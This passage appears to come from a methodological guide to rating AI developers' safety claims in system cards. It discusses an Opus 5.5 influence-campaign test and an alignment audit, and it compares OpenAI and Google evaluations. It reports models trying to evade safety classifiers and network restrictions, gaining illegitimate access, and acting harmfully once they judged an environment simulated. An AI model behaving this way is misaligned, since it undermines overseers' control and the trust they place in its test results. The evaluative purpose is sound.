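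The system card would benefit most from stating which result would have been inconsistent with Anthropic's judgment, such as a speedrun score that would have made the company reconsider. Readers would then know how rigorously the outside testing had checked that judgment.

The profile also needs a dated note about METR's November estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. That rate is close to the doubling in Anthropic's September judgment. The estimate doesn't show that the judgment was wrong when Anthropic made it, but a reader in December should know about both.

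### The simulated influence campaign

For claim 4, Anthropic tested how well a "helpful-only" variant of Opus 5.5 could plan and run a covert influence operation in a simulation. Anthropic found the variant "more capable than Claude Opus 5" and slightly less capable than Mythos 5.1.

Two things are unclear about which systems Anthropic compared. The September summary describes the variant as having reduced safety training, while the July card describes the helpful-only version of Opus 5 as having no safeguards at all. Both descriptions could refer to the same procedure, but a rater shouldn't assume so. The summary also names the comparison model simply as Opus 5. Anthropic presumably means the helpful-only version, because the July card says that the fully trained Opus 5 refused these tasks, and beating a model that refuses would show very little.

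*Agentic Influence Campaigns* describes the original version of the test, which Anthropic introduced with Claude Mythos Preview. The model gets tools for a simulated social media platform and has to run a whole campaign, not just write posts. Moderators and opposing users obstruct it. One of the two scenarios was a campaign to suppress voting.

Anthropic had updated the test by July, so the number of scenarios may have changed. If there are still only two, the data can't support a broad claim. Suppose the new variant led by 10 points in one scenario and 20 in the other. Its average lead would be 15 points, but the 95% confidence interval for the average lead across all campaigns of this kind would run from about −49 to +79, because two scenarios are too few to estimate well how much the lead varies from one scenario to another. More runs of the same scenarios would make the result more precise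 only for those two.

The result bears directly on what someone could do with the model after removing its safeguards, and much less on what ordinary customers could do. The summary also warns that Opus 5.5 did worse than Opus 5 on refusals in multi-turn conversations about influence operations. Together, the two results suggest more ability and somewhat weaker resistance to misuse, but they come from different tests and different versions of the model, so neither shows how well the released model would run a campaign.

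This claim is unflattering, and a company has little reason to exaggerate how well its model spreads propaganda. That belongs in a note beside the provenance rating, but it doesn't justify extra credit because it doesn't make the test larger or easier to repeat.

The most useful missing information is how close the variant came to a dangerous level of capability. In July, Anthropic wrote that the helpful-only Opus 5 was "well below the capability needed to run an autonomous operation". Opus 5.5 could be more capable than Opus 5 and still be well below that level, or it could have passed it. One sentence stating which is true would be more useful to most readers than the exact scores.

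### Misalignment risk

The fifth claim is normative. Anthropic says its overall assessment "remains that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low", and refers readers to its August risk report. A risk report covers all of the company's models at the time, so the claim applies to more than Opus 5.5.

The word "remains" could mislead readers about how long the rating had been in place. In July, Anthropic assessed the overall alignment risk for Opus 5 as "very low", so the rating worsened by one step between July and August.

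This change also helps show how much weight the tests carried. The launch page describes Opus 5.5 as the strongest model so far on Anthropic's automated behavioral audit, its most comprehensive alignment test. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*, reports that the audit covered roughly 2,000 scenarios and that the model beat recent Claude models on nearly every measure. Opus 5.5 did better than Opus 5 on the audit but has a worse risk rating, so Anthropic must have based the "low" rating largely on things other than the audit score.

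The audit's size would matter more for a narrower claim. If a type of behavior never appeared in 2,000 independent scenarios, its true rate in such scenarios would probably be below 0.15%. Some of the behavior that worries Anthropic is much rarer. While monitoring its own use of Opus 5, the company occasionally caught the model trying to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions and, more rarely, trying to get into a service by illegitimate means. These attempts appeared in less than 0.01% of monitored outputs. At a rate of 0.01%, an audit of 2,000 scenarios would have about an 82% chance of missing the behavior. Ruling out that rate would take about 30,000 scenarios in which the behavior never appeared. Auditors design scenarios to tempt the model, so they should see it more often than in ordinary use, but nobody outside the company can tell how much more often.

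How well simulations predict real behavior is also uncertain. When Anthropic investigated cybersecurity incidents involving its models, it recreated the situations in simulation. The models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, and Anthropic was cautious about applying the results to the real world. The tests still had some predictive value, since Mythos 5, which had been involved in one of the incidents, did unusually badly on tests of related behavior such as recklessness.

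METR's testing of Opus 5.5 provides no evidence for this claim, because METR did not try to assess the model's alignment. METR's October review of the risk report is relevant to the argument, and the profile should link to it.

Raters could disagree most about this row. One might rate statistical support "weak" instead of "not applicable", because the audit is a sample, though one too small to support claims about catastrophes. A rater who has read the risk report closely and finds its assumptions plausible might raise relevance to "moderate". The table rates relevance "weak" because the conclusion needs three assumptions: that the audit provokes the important failures, that the model behaves the same way outside the audit, and that monitoring catches what the audit misses.

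The claim would benefit most from a definition of "low" and an example of a finding that would have raised the rating to the next level. The best addition to the evidence would be an incident rate for Opus 5.5 from Anthropic's own use, with the number of outputs Anthropic monitored, because real use bears more directly on the conclusion than any simulation does.

### A claim from OpenAI and one from Google

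The same procedure works on reports in other styles, although it leaves different entries open. The OpenAI claim below concerns GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026. The Google claim comes from the spring 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 Pro that Reed and colleagues studied, so it illustrates a reporting style and may not reflect Google's current practice.

| | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| **Claim** | It responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to challenging requests | Its score on a virology test |
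| **Single verdict** | Supported | Supported |
| **Statistical support** | Not assessable: no counts in the overview | Moderate: Google gave a confidence interval, but not everything needed to check it |
| **Reproducibility** | Weak: some requests came from real users, whose conversations are normally private | Weak: Google did not fully describe the prompts and tools |
| **Provenance** | First-party; summary only | First-party; summary only |
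| **Relevance** | Moderate: realistic requests, but the selection is unclear | Strong for the score, weak for a comparison with experts |

In its safety overview, OpenAI says that the challenging requests came from real use and from people who deliberately tried to make the model misbehave. This is a reason to think the test is more realistic than a set of invented prompts. But the comparison between the old and new models depends on how OpenAI chose the requests. Suppose each model has a 10% chance of mishandling any request, at random. If a developer builds a test from requests that the old model mishandled, the old model's original responses all count as failures, while the new model will fail about 10% of the time. The old model would also fail only about 10% of the time on a second try. OpenAI may well have avoided this problem by running both models afresh on the same requests. A sentence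 confirming this would raise the relevance rating.

A rater should also split the claim. OpenAI calls the change a "Pareto improvement", meaning that the model got better in at least one respect without getting worse in another. The two respects here are handling unsafe requests safely and avoiding unnecessary refusals, and each needs its own evidence. OpenAI's heading describes the model as "significantly safer", which could refer to a statistical test or just mean "much safer". A rater should record the ambiguity rather than choose the stronger reading.

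A profile should name the versions of both the document and the model, because the document can change. According to the change log in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company revised the alignment section six days after publication to clarify which tests it had constructed after training and to add that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. Someone who rated the original card might have given the same results a different relevance rating.

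Gemini's score is valid as a description of how the model did on the test, but it does not support a claim that the model outperforms experts, because the model and the experts took the test in different formats.
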